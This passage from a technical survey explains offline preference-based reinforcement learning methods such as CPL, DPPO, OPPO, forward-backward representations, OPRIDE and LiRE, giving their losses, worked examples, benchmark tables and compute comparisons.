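DPPO, the method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, makes no claim about rewards or regret. It defines the distance d between a policy and a segment as the average gap between the action the policy would take and the recorded action. A good policy should be closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones, so the basic loss for a pair is

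−log σ(d(rejected) − d(preferred)).

If the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. If a policy adds noise of fixed size to its chosen action, log π(a | s) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance to the recorded action. Hejna and colleagues computed log π(a | s) this way in their robot-arm tests, so in practice CPL and DPPO train on similar losses despite their different assumptions.

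To use the unlabelled trajectories, DPPO first trains a transformer to predict which of two segments the judge would prefer. It then draws pairs from the full dataset, labels them with these predictions and trains the policy on the labelled pairs. A smoothness penalty keeps the prediction close to 50% for two segments that overlap almost completely, which a person could hardly tell apart. DPPO still has two stages, but it needs no reward for single steps and no value functions.

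The experiments used 100 to 500 human comparisons per dataset and ran on one RTX 3090 graphics card. The table shows the average score within each group.

| Recordings | True reward, implicit Q-learning | Preference Transformer, implicit Q-learning | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 73 | 48 | 55 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 92 | 87 | 103 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen | 53 | 48 | 76 |
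| Kitchen tasks | 55 | 44 | 51 |

The pen task has 24-dimensional actions, and the paper suggests that this makes value functions hard to learn. DPPO outscored a method that used the true rewards, which supports this explanation because reward errors can't account for that method's lower score.

### A code for preferred behaviour

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), which learns compact descriptions of behaviour and searches them for the kind the judge prefers. An encoder turns each unlabelled trajectory into a code z, a list of numbers, and a policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the trajectory from z.

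The comparisons then train the encoder and a separate code z*, which represents the preferred behaviour. For a pair with codes z⁺ and z⁻, the loss is

max(‖z* − z⁺‖ − ‖z* − z⁻‖ + m, 0).

The loss reaches zero once z* is closer to the preferred trajectory's code than to the other trajectory's code by at least the margin m. With m = 1, if z* is 3.0 from the preferred code and 2.5 from the other, the loss is 1.5. Training alternates between the two parts, and the final policy is π(a | s, z*). OPPO uses no reward or value function, and the user doesn't have to request a return, as they would with a Decision Transformer.

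On nine locomotion datasets with a scripted judge, OPPO's total score was 718, compared with 683 for a Decision Transformer with fitted rewards and 715 for one with true rewards. Replacing z* with the code of the best recorded trajectory lowered OPPO's score to 582, so learning the code works better than copying the best example. On the three hopper datasets, OPPO's total fell from 283 with 50,000 labels to 251 with 500.

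Kang and colleagues and Hejna and Sadigh both tested on the same eight human-labelled datasets from Kim and colleagues, four for locomotion and four for a robot arm:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward, implicit Q-learning | 81.5 |
| Ordinary reward model, run by Kim and colleagues | 67.6 |
| Ordinary reward model, run by Hejna and Sadigh | 83.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 |
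| IPL | 79.2 |
| OPPO | 92.2 |

Careful tuning and data augmentation raised the ordinary reward model's score by 16 points, about twice OPPO's lead over the tuned version. OPPO also uses transformers and ran with only three random seeds, so its lead may not come entirely from removing the reward.

### Measured savings from contrastive learning

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks with 64-step segments. The two-stage baseline fitted a reward function and then ran implicit Q-learning. The imitation baseline learned to imitate all segments, then only the preferred ones. The table gives average success rates. "All pairs" means about 3.1 million comparisons, which is too many for people to label, so only a script could supply them.

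| Data | Imitation | Two-stage | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 segments, all pairs, state measurements | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| 2,500 segments, all pairs, camera images | 53% | 61% | 65% |
| 20,000 segments, 10,000 pairs, state measurements | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| 20,000 segments, 10,000 pairs, camera images | 54% | 65% | 65% |

Training on images for 200,000 steps on one Titan RTX graphics card took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with the two-stage method, or 1.6 times as long. These times are for the datasets with 10,000 pairs, on which CPL was no more successful than the two-stage method. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and the two-stage method had 9.6 million.

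The factor depends on how the baseline is trained. Both methods used the same batches of 48 pairs, or 6,144 images per update. CPL needs whole segments because its loss compares sums over them, so its memory use grows with segment length. Implicit Q-learning can train on single transitions and might have needed far fewer images.

The labels suited CPL's assumption, since a script computed them from the regret under an expert policy. Even these labels were uncertain. Hejna and colleagues estimated regret in four ways that should agree in theory, but any two agreed on only 44% to 74% of comparisons.

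On four locomotion datasets with 100 or 500 human labels, CPL averaged 85, compared with 80 for the two-stage method and 88 for Preference Transformer. Because there were so few labels, CPL also needed an extra network, a preference predictor like DPPO's, which Hejna and colleagues trained first and used to label more pairs.

Later work has used CPL but has not settled how it compares with planning. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses CPL to train policies on preference labels from a vision-language model. In Kang and Oh's 2025 Meta-World tests, both DPPO and IPL ranked below APPO and the plain two-stage method.

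### Actions that nobody recorded

A loss on labelled pairs depends only on differences between log-probabilities, so it can stay low while the policy moves to actions outside the data. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. Suppose a judge compares carrying the can with dragging it, prefers each half the time, and never sees a throw. The loss is 0.69 for a policy that carries and drags with probability 0.5 each, and also for one that carries with probability 0.1, drags with 0.1 and throws with 0.8.

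DPO's reference model doesn't break this tie, because dividing by fixed reference probabilities changes the comparison by the same amount for both policies. CPL's remedy, adapted from DPPO, is to multiply the rejected segment's total by a number λ between 0 and 1:

−log σ(α Σ₊ log π(a | s) − λα Σ₋ log π(a | s)).

Raising the probability of both segments now lowers the loss. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy that never throws has a loss of 0.88, and the one that mostly throws has a loss of 1.43. At λ = 0, the rejected segment no longer affects the loss, so minimizing the loss only trains the policy to copy the preferred segment.

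Imitating the recordings before training on the comparisons also starts the policy close to the data. Hejna and colleagues found that this improved some results and worsened others. They suggest it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful.

### What happens to the unlabelled trajectories

Like binary reward labelling, CPL and DPO ignore trajectories without labels, except where they serve for imitation beforehand.

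| Method | What it trains | Use of unlabelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| CPL, DPO | Policy | None in the loss |
| IPL | Q-functions, V, policy | Training V, the penalty and the policy |
| DPPO | Preference predictor, policy | Source of new pairs for the predictor to label |
| OPPO | Encoder, policy, preferred code | Learning to reproduce behaviour |

Without a value function, CPL and DPPO can't combine the good parts of different recordings as implicit Q-learning does. If a clip with a clumsy grasp and a good release is preferred to one with a good grasp and a drop, both methods make the good grasp less likely, along with the drop. CPL needs another comparison to correct this mistake, such as one between two clips that show only the grasps.

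### When the judge does not think in terms of regret

CPL's derivation fails if the judge prefers clips with more reward. Suppose the arm earns 1 for every step that the can is in the bin. One clip shows the arm idling with the can already there, and another shows a perfect grasp far from the bin. The judge prefers the idle clip because its summed reward is higher. Under the regret model, neither clip contains a mistake, so this preference counts as evidence against the grasp, and CPL makes the grasp less likely.

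This may have happened in the human-labelled walker recordings from many policies, where CPL scored 48 and Preference Transformer 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that these labels don't follow the regret model closely, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. CPL's best result was on the medium-expert hopper recordings, where it scored 109 and Preference Transformer 87, but those are a weaker test of preference learning.

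Ren and Xie keep the assumption of summed rewards, so OPAC has to plan but doesn't rely on the judge to anticipate what happens after a clip ends.

### How the loss and the coverage affect the result

Many variants of DPO differ only in their loss function and reference. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse them together for language models. Let

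z = log [π(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x)],

where μ is a fixed base model. DPO applies the logistic loss to βz, with its reference model as μ. A variant called IPO uses the squared loss (z − τ)², where τ is a chosen target. Others use no base model, which amounts to setting μ = 1.

Agarwal and colleagues bound the KL divergence between a benchmark policy and the learned one. The benchmark is the policy that minimises the expected loss for every prompt and pair of answers. If the learned policy's expected loss is within ε of the minimum, the bound is proportional to √ε. It also depends on two constants:

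- The curvature of the loss determines how far the log-probabilities can be wrong when the loss is nearly minimal. Higher curvature gives a smaller bound.
- The coverage constant compares errors on the benchmark's answers with errors on the recorded ones. Poor coverage gives a larger bound, whichever loss the designer chooses.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens, as measured by κ. With eight wins out of ten, the logistic loss with β = 1 is lowest at z = 1.39, as in the can example, and the squared loss with τ = 1 is lowest at z = 0.6. The difference is clearest when verdicts are unanimous. With ten wins out of ten, the logistic loss has no minimum, while the squared loss is lowest at z = 1.

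The two losses therefore lead to different policies, and each is measured against its own benchmark in the theorem. A smaller bound alone doesn't show that the squared loss gives better answers, but the squared loss did outperform the logistic loss in a small summarisation experiment. Removing the reference model made the results slightly but consistently worse.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite reports that these methods move probability to answers outside the data and can collapse if training continues too long. Adding an imitation term or stopping training early limits how far the policy can move, and they analyze both as restrictions on the set of allowed policies. Their study covers only single answers, so it does not show how errors build up over many steps.

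### PREFINE

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, adapt DPO to control tasks where an existing policy earns high rewards but takes too many risks. They use 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. DPO needs two actions in the same state, but recorded states rarely match exactly, so the current policy supplies the second action:

1. For each state in a safe trajectory, PREFINE samples an action from the policy and treats the recorded action as preferred.
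2. For each state in an unsafe trajectory, it treats the sampled action as preferred and the recorded one as rejected.
3. It applies the DPO loss to each pair, with the original policy as the reference, and adds an imitation term, −λ log π(a | s), for the safe actions.

Sampling an action doesn't require interacting with the environment, so the method stays offline. But no judge compared these pairs, and a sampled action may be safer than the recorded one that PREFINE treats as preferred. By the paper's measure, 62% of the comparisons in the half-cheetah task had contradictory safety labels late in training, down from 70%.

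The tests covered 12 simulated tasks. Rewards and costs are normalised, and a cost below 1 counts as safe. The table shows averages of the published results. SafeDICE and CPQ are earlier methods for learning safe policies offline.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitating the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
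| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE lowers the original reward by about a quarter on average, though the simulated ant's reward stayed at 0.93 while the reward in a ball-rolling task fell from 0.95 to 0.41. In a separate test with the plain DPO loss, the cost fell further but the return collapsed within the first 10,000 steps. Verma and colleagues conclude that the imitation term is essential.

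On the walker task, fine-tuning with PREFINE took about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE and CPQ each took more than ten. The 1.5 hours exclude training the original policy, which has to be done first. PREFINE makes one backward pass per batch, whereas SafeDICE and CPQ solve nested or adversarial problems. The paper states that all methods were timed on identical hardware, though it names an A100 graphics card in one place and a V100 in another.

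## Learning a representation before using the comparisons

Suppose a second judge wants the robot arm to stack the cans instead of binning them. The two-stage pipeline then has to fit a new reward and run another million updates, even though the recordings are the same. Much of that work goes into learning how the environment responds to actions, which doesn't depend on the judge. A program can learn this once, before using any comparisons, and reuse the result for every task that shares the recordings.

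### The successor measure

The reusable part is a prediction of where a policy will go. The successor measure m^π(s, a, s′) is the discounted time that policy π spends in state s′ after taking action a in state s:

m^π(s, a, s′) = sum over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ × P(the state after t steps is s′).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy gets the can into the bin after 10 steps and leaves it there. The successor measure of "can in the bin" is then 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + …, or about 3.5. For a policy that takes 20 steps, it is about 1.2.

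The definition doesn't involve a reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the Q-function of π is a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of m^π(s, a, s′) r(s′).

Anyone who knows a policy's successor measure can therefore evaluate that policy under any reward without more learning. But a table with an entry for every pair of states would be far too large for a robot, and every policy has its own successor measure.

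### Forward and backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, deal with both difficulties using two neural networks. They index a family of policies π_z by a vector z of d numbers. The forward network F(s, a, z) and the backward network B(s′) also output d numbers each, and training aims for

m^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′),

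where ρ(s′) is the share of recorded states that equal s′. Roughly, F describes where the policy is heading and B describes how a state can be reached. The best policy for a reward then follows in three steps:

1. Put the factorisation into the formula for Q. The Q-function of π_z under reward r becomes F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the recorded states.
2. Let π_z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z in each state.
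3. Set z = z_r. The policy now always picks the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. A policy with this property is optimal, so π_{z_r} is the best policy for r.

A new reward therefore requires one average and no planning.

Touati and Ollivier illustrate this with a ring of positions. If the ring has 12 positions, numbered like a clock, position n can have B(n) = (cos 30n°, sin 30n°), and F for an action can be the B of the position it leads to. To reach position 3, the policy uses z = B(3) = (0, 1). At position 5, moving to 4 scores 0.87, staying scores 0.5 and moving to 6 scores 0, so the policy moves to 4.

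Two numbers are enough to compute a policy that reaches any single position, but they can't represent every reward. For example, if positions 3 and 9 are equally rewarding, B(3) + B(9) is (0, 0), so every action gets the same score.

Training uses the recorded transitions, each from a state s and action a to a next state s₁. In the form given in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the loss is the average of

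[F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · B̄(s′)]² − 2 F(s, a, z) · B(s₁),

where s′ is another recorded state, z is random, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term makes predictions from successive states agree. The second raises the prediction for the state that actually came next. Each transition can train many policies, because the program can pair it with any z. However, π_z(s₁) may be an action that nobody recorded, so the overestimation that affects ordinary Q-learning can occur here too.

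### What one representation can hold

With finitely many states and actions, an exact factorisation exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs, but in practice d is much smaller. Touati and Ollivier prove that, if F is fitted perfectly to a given B, the resulting policy is optimal for the closest reward that is a weighted sum of B's outputs. Any part of the reward that can't be written as such a sum is lost. In a grid maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

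*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) tested several such methods, and forward-backward representations performed best overall. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) that when d is too small for an exact factorisation, the errors in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also show that the usual convergence proof fails because F and the policies depend on each other. In an environment with only three states, training hadn't reached the right answer after 100,000 updates.

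Their alternative predicts only which states the behaviour policy reaches, then improves on that policy once. With true rewards, it raised the average return of a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645 but lowered a two-legged walker's from 400 to 379. Yang and colleagues got 562 on the four-legged robot with the original method, so results also vary with the implementation.

### Finding z from comparisons

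Comparisons don't supply the rewards needed to compute z_r. FB-PbRL, the method of Yang and colleagues, searches for z directly. While the pre-trained networks stay frozen, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Assume the reward is linear in the backward features, r(s) = ψ · B(s), for some unknown weights ψ.
2. Put this into the formula for z_r. The result is z = Cψ, where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the recordings. If C is invertible, ψ = C⁻¹z.
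3. Let b⁺ and b⁻ be the averages of B over the preferred and rejected segments. If each segment has k steps, the returns are kψ · b⁺ and kψ · b⁻.
4. Apply the Bradley–Terry model with temperature k. The probability of the verdict is σ(zᵀC⁻¹(b⁺ − b⁻)).
5. Pre-training includes a penalty that pushes C towards the identity matrix, which makes the features nearly orthonormal. With C equal to the identity, the loss for a pair is

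   −log σ(z · b⁺ − z · b⁻).

This is logistic regression with b⁺ − b⁻ in place of the usual difference in features, so it is convex in z. Yang and colleagues say z typically has a few hundred dimensions, but they used 50 or 100 in their tests. Once the program has computed the segment averages, a gradient over 2,000 pairs with d = 100 takes about 400,000 multiplications.

On the clock, suppose the judge prefers a clip at position 3 to one at position 9. Starting from z = (0, 0), a gradient step of size 1 moves z to (0, 1), which points at position 3. If the judge then prefers position 12 to position 6, the next step moves z to (1, 1), which points halfway between positions 1 and 2.

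The frozen search is equivalent to fitting a linear reward, because C⁻¹z is a reward function. It saves only the planning computation that would normally follow, although Yang and colleagues present it as a way to avoid learning a reward model. They connect its loss to SimCLR, a 2020 method for learning image features from matched and unmatched pairs.

Both conditions in the derivation hold only approximately. To test linearity, Yang and colleagues regressed the true rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, on the frozen features. The mean squared errors ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058, which they call very low. The largest, for the task of making a running robot walk, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24. Touati and Ollivier's bound would then allow a loss of at least 24 when the highest possible discounted return is 50. The smallest is for a goal that the recordings rarely reach, so predicting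 zero everywhere would also give a small error.

Yang and colleagues found that all eigenvalues of C stayed above 0.0001 on the walker tasks. This makes C invertible but doesn't show that it is close to the identity, as orthonormality requires. If C isn't close to the identity, the simplified loss finds ψ instead of z, though multiplying ψ by C would recover z.

Their program also replaces the inner product with cosine similarity and fixes the length of z. The fixed length keeps z finite, but the convexity argument applies only to the inner-product version.

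Yang and colleagues adapt the error bound of Zhu and colleagues to show that the policy's shortfall depends on the error of the representation, the ratio of d to the number of comparisons M, and how well the comparisons cover the d directions. A small d lowers the ratio and makes coverage easier, since a few hundred segments can cover 100 directions. The search has no pessimistic rule for uncovered directions.

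### Fine-tuning around one task

Pre-training has to prepare F for every z that a judge might later want. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* is about how to choose the training vectors. In Yang and colleagues' tests, half of the training vectors were random directions and half were the backward features of recorded states. The vector that fits a judge's comparisons may lie in a region where F received little training. Yang and colleagues plotted the z found by a frozen search on a walking task, and it lay far from the features of the recorded segments. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also argues for an extra adaptation step to find better policies in the family π_z.

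FB-PbRL therefore continues training all the networks, starting from the pre-trained weights. Each update has four parts:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled transitions and reduce the pre-training loss at the current z, instead of at random ones.
2. Take a batch of comparisons and use the preference loss to adjust both z and B. A tie counts as one verdict in each direction.
3. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher F(s, a, z) · z.
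4. Rescale z to its fixed length.

The problem is no longer convex because B changes along with z. The networks also become specialised, so each new task needs its own copy of the pre-trained weights and its own fine-tuning.

### Results on 16 control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on four simulated bodies, with four tasks for each, using their recordings of task-free exploration. A scripted judge labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. Each result is an average over five random seeds. Two of the five earlier methods could choose which pairs the judge labelled, an advantage FB-PbRL didn't have.

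The table gives average returns, again out of about 1,000. The last column comes from a separate test in which the original forward-backward method received 10,000 true rewards and no fine-tuning.

| Body | Best earlier method | Search alone | With fine-tuning | Frozen, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313.4 | 423.7 | 621.7 | 385.6 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 533.4 | 762.9 | 719.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 | 561.7 |
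| PointMass | 337.5 | 69.1 | 570.8 | 398.5 |

Some of the published averages don't match the individual task scores. The paper gives an average of 344.7 for search alone on Cheetah, but the four task scores average 423.7. It also gives the fine-tuned Walker average as 794.5 in one place, but the individual scores average 762.9.

On PointMass, the four-corner task, search alone does worse than three of the five earlier methods. A frozen representation scored 398.5 on this task with true rewards, so the representation can't be the only problem. The comparisons were probably uninformative. Most segments never come near the goal, and nearly all pairs would have counted as ties under the usual rule. Yang and colleagues made the judge choose a winner even in these cases, so many of its choices depended on tiny differences in return.

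Yang and colleagues also trained forward-backward networks with a fitted reward model instead of the preference loss. The averages were 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, which are lower than FB-PbRL's scores but well above those of the earlier methods. Most of the lead on Walker therefore comes from the forward-backward training. This also suggests that the offline algorithm was a large part of the reason fitted rewards with implicit Q-learning scored only about 250 on Walker.

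FB-PbRL needs few labels on some tasks. On Quadruped, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered its average return by only about 10%. It also outperformed the earlier methods on Quadruped when Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels.

### Human labels

With 200 human comparisons on the Meta-World task of pressing a button from above, FB-PbRL succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 70% for the method of Choi and colleagues. The standard deviations are about nine points, so the one-point difference doesn't show that either method is better.

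Yang and colleagues also used two sets of recordings of a robotic hand turning a pen, each with 100 human comparisons. On recordings of human demonstrations, FB-PbRL scored 70 and DPPO scored 76. On recordings from a policy that imitates such demonstrations, FB-PbRL scored 89 and DPPO scored 75.

These pen scores are weak evidence of learning from preferences. Yang and colleagues checked the human labels against the true reward and found that 60% were wrong in the first set and 55% in the second, both worse than chance. The basic forward-backward model also failed on this task, so they added encoders and an imitation component. The imitation may account for much of the score.

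### When pre-training pays for itself

Pre-training on one body's five million transitions took three million updates of 1,024 transitions each, so it processed about three billion transitions. The amount of computation is the same whether the judge later supplies 200 comparisons or 2,000.

On the walker tasks, fine-tuning passed the strongest earlier method after about an hour, not counting pre-training. For all four walker tasks on RTX 3090 graphics cards, Yang and colleagues report 18.5 hours of pre-training and 50 hours of fine-tuning. The strongest earlier method, by Shin, Dragan and Brown, took 24 hours to fit reward models and 20 hours to run offline reinforcement learning.

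Full fine-tuning therefore takes 12.5 hours per task, while the earlier method takes 11 hours per task in total. At those rates, FB-PbRL is slower for any number of tasks, even when they share the pre-training. If fine-tuning stops after one hour, FB-PbRL takes 18.5 + n hours for n tasks and the earlier method takes 11n, so FB-PbRL is faster for two or more tasks.

The earlier method can also stop early. Yang and colleagues saw no improvement after its first 200,000 updates, but the timings cover a million. Stopping at 200,000 would cut its offline stage from five hours to about one, bringing the total to seven hours per task.

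| Use of the representation | Hours for n tasks | Tasks needed if the earlier method takes 11 hours | Tasks needed if it takes 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.5 + 12.5n | Never pays | Never pays |
| One hour of fine-tuning | 18.5 + n | 2 | 4 |
| Search alone, ignoring its small cost | 18.5 | 2 | 3 |

The result for full fine-tuning is sensitive to the timings. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues give rough figures of 20 hours for pre-training and 10 for fine-tuning on a mix of graphics cards. With those figures and 11 hours for the earlier method, full fine-tuning would take less total time from the 21st task onward.

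These counts compare only time. The average Walker return reaches 763 after the full 12.5 hours, while the earlier method levels off at about 254 however long it runs. The tasks also have to share a body and a set of recordings, because Yang and colleagues pre-trained a separate representation for each body.

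## Using fewer comparisons

The methods so far take the M comparisons as given. Using fewer can save the judge's time, which depends on how many pairs need labels, and computation, which depends on how many pairs the program processes and how often. A method can reduce one while leaving the other unchanged or even increasing it. With 200 pairs instead of 2,000, FB-PbRL lost only about 10% of its return on the Quadruped tasks, but its pre-training took just as long. In the standard pipeline, fewer labels don't shorten the offline reinforcement learning stage either.

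### Choosing among labelled pairs

If the labels already exist, dropping some of them saves only computation. A program could choose which pairs to keep by their margin, the difference z between the two predicted returns. Keeping only the closest pairs would be a mistake, even though the slope of the logistic curve falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.007 at z = 5, where the verdict is nearly certain. If two clips deliver the same number of cans, z is 0 and the verdict gives no information about the value of a can. With a single feature, a pair's information about the weight is proportional to the slope times z², which is greatest near z = 2.4, where the judge picks the better clip about 92% of the time.

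Filtering comparisons by their verdicts can also distort the fit. In the earlier example, the judge preferred more cans in eight of ten comparisons. If a program discards the other two verdicts as likely mistakes, the remaining eight all agree and the fitted weight grows without limit. Dropping five pairs at random would leave the expected share of verdicts favoring more cans at 80%.

Selecting pairs also takes computation, because the program has to score every pair, including those it discards. A backward pass through a network takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass, so scoring all the pairs takes about a third as much work as one pass of training. If a language model trains for a single pass, keeping half the pairs takes 1/3 + 1/2, or 5/6, of the original work. Keeping 70% takes slightly more work than using everything. For a small reward network that trains for thousands of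 passes, scoring adds negligible work. In the one-pass experiments of Li, Qian and colleagues, selecting pairs by predicted reward added only 1% to 2% to the training time and changed accuracy by −0.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Asking where value estimates disagree

Choosing which recordings to label can save the judge's time. An obvious rule is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes questions on pairs that can't change the best policy. For example, the reward models may disagree about two actions whose exact rewards are very uncertain, but if both actions end the task badly, the best policy avoids them whatever the judge answers.

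OPRIDE therefore compares value functions, which include what happens after the clip:

1. Fit several reward models to the labels collected so far, each on a different random resample.
2. Train a value function for each reward model with implicit Q-learning.
3. Find the two recorded trajectories A and B that maximise

   | [V₁(A) − V₂(A)] − [V₁(B) − V₂(B)] |,

   where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions.
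4. Ask the judge to compare A with B, add the label and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Label all the recordings with the average reward and train the final policy.

Suppose V₁ gives carrying a value of 8 and dragging 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 6. The differences V₁ − V₂ are 4 and −3, so the pair's score is 4 − (−3) = 7. The two functions rank the clips in opposite orders, so the verdict will count against one of them. If a third clip has values of 9 under V₁ and 5 under V₂, its difference is also 4, and comparing it with carrying scores 0. The functions give these two clips different values, but both rate the third clip 1 higher than carrying.

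With two value functions, the best pair in step 3 consists of the trajectory with the largest V₁ − V₂ and the one with the smallest, so the program can find it in one pass over the candidates.

OPRIDE limits over-optimisation by lowering the discount factor in step 5 from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of transitions in each batch whose Q-value estimates vary most. An expected future return of 10 then counts as 7 instead of 9.9. This is a form of pessimism as long as returns are positive. If returns were negative, a lower discount factor would make uncertain behaviour look better.

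Yang and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall for a theoretical version with confidence sets. When all the questions come from recorded trajectories, the bound is, leaving out logarithms, of order

√(C_B / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κ d_E / (M(1 − γ))) + √(C_s / (N(1 − γ))).

C_B and C_s measure how well the recorded trajectories cover the best policy. The Eluder dimension d_E is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier results never determine the next one. For linear rewards, it is about d. Only the middle term shrinks as labels accumulate, so more labels can't make up for missing trajectories. The published statement for recorded trajectories omits κ, but its proof uses a confidence set whose size depends on κ.

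### What ten questions can achieve

In the main tests, each method received ten comparisons of 50-step segments, judged by a script. Each task had 1,000 recorded Meta-World trajectories, 950 of them from a policy that acted at random 80% of the time. The published normalised returns over all 24 tasks average 61 for OPRIDE, 36 for Preference Transformer, and 33 for a method that chooses comparisons on which reward models disagree. A 2021 method that, like OPRIDE, chooses comparisons for what they reveal about the best policy averaged 53, so most of OPRIDE's lead over the weaker methods probably comes from choosing comparisons this way.

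An ablation on seven of the tasks separates the two parts of OPRIDE:

| How the program picks pairs | Discount factor | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Fixed | 46 |
| At random | Lowered where uncertain | 58 |
| Reward models disagree | Lowered where uncertain | 57 |
| Value functions disagree | Lowered where uncertain | 83 |

Choosing questions by how much the rewards disagree did no better here than choosing them at random. Another ablation, which penalises uncertain rewards instead of lowering the discount factor, is less informative. Its scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for random questions with that penalty, so it seems to change how questions are chosen as well.

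Some tasks hardly test preference learning, because a wrong reward scores almost as well as OPRIDE. On the pushing task, a reward of zero everywhere scored 58 and OPRIDE scored 59. On the football task, the negative of the true reward scored 44 and OPRIDE scored 45. But on the task of pushing a coffee cup, the best wrong reward scored only 8, while OPRIDE scored 59. On the hammer task, OPRIDE's score rose from 50 with 10 comparisons to 76 with 20, then levelled off at about 80 with more.

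Selecting the questions takes a lot of computation. Before choosing question number c, the program trains the value functions for 10,000 × c steps. If training restarts each round, ten questions take 550,000 steps and 100 questions take about 50 million. At the speed Kostrikov and colleagues measured, 550,000 steps take 11 minutes, which is longer than Kim and colleagues took to label a whole set of comparisons by hand. For clips that anyone can judge at a glance, labelling more randomly chosen comparisons may therefore be faster. OPRIDE makes more sense when the judge is a scarce expert, though that expert has to wait for each new question.

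### Ranked lists

Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, gets more training pairs from each of the judge's answers by building a ranked list of segments. To place a new segment, the judge compares it with the one in the middle of the list. The search continues in the upper or lower half, depending on the verdict, until one position is left. If the judge declares a tie, the new segment joins the tied segment's group and the search stops.

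Without ties, a list of 16 segments needs at most 49 comparisons:

| Segment added | Comparisons for each, at most | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd and 4th | 2 | 5 |
| 5th to 8th | 3 | 17 |
| 9th to 16th | 4 | 49 |

The finished list implies a preference label for all 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. The advantage grows with the length of the list, since sorting n segments takes on the order of n log n comparisons and gives labels for about n²/2 pairs. However, the list covers only 16 segments, while 49 separate comparisons could have covered 98.

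In the experiments, each list was limited to 100 comparisons. Ties shortened many searches, so a list held about 47 segments and each label produced about 11 training pairs. With 500 labels, the reward model trains on roughly 5,700 pairs. If the program processes each pair separately, one pass takes 11 times as much work as with 500 independent pairs. If it runs the network once per segment and reuses the returns, it evaluates about 237 segments, compared with 1,000 for the independent pairs.

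With 200 labels, LiRE reached an average success rate of 66% on the eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 44% for an ordinary reward model with 1,000 independent labels. But LiRE also changes the preference model. It makes the returns positive and sets the probability that segment A is preferred to segment B at R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), which Choi and colleagues call a linear score function. For example, returns of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.75. This model spreads out the estimates for good segments, which makes them easier to distinguish when training the policy.

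The published results for 500 labels make it possible to separate the effects. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Training data | Preference model | 300 passes | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Logistic | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked lists | Logistic | 46% | 75% |
| Independent pairs | Linear score | 54% | – |
| Ranked lists | Linear score | 75% | 81% |

After 300 training passes, ranking alone adds only about 5 points, and most of the improvement also requires the linear score. After 5,000 passes, ranked lists with the ordinary logistic model do as well as LiRE did after 300. Longer training also raised the ordinary model from 40% to 57% without new labels, which is more than it gained from doubling the number of labels. When labels are scarce, it therefore makes sense to check first that the reward model has trained for long enough.

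A small test with a human judge gave a similar result. One of the researchers made 200 comparisons per method for the task of pressing a button from above. With the logistic model, the success rate was 38% for independent pairs and 78% for ranked lists.

The method needs preferences without cycles, and one wrong answer can produce several false preferences. Suppose a new segment is better than all 15 in the list, but the judge gets the first comparison wrong. Even if every later answer is right, the segment ends up just below the middle one, and eight of the 15 preferences implied by its position are false. In the tests, however, LiRE with 30% of its labels corrupted still outperformed independent pairs with clean labels on the lever task. Several judges can't easily share one list because each comparison depends on the last answer, but they can build separate lists at the same time.

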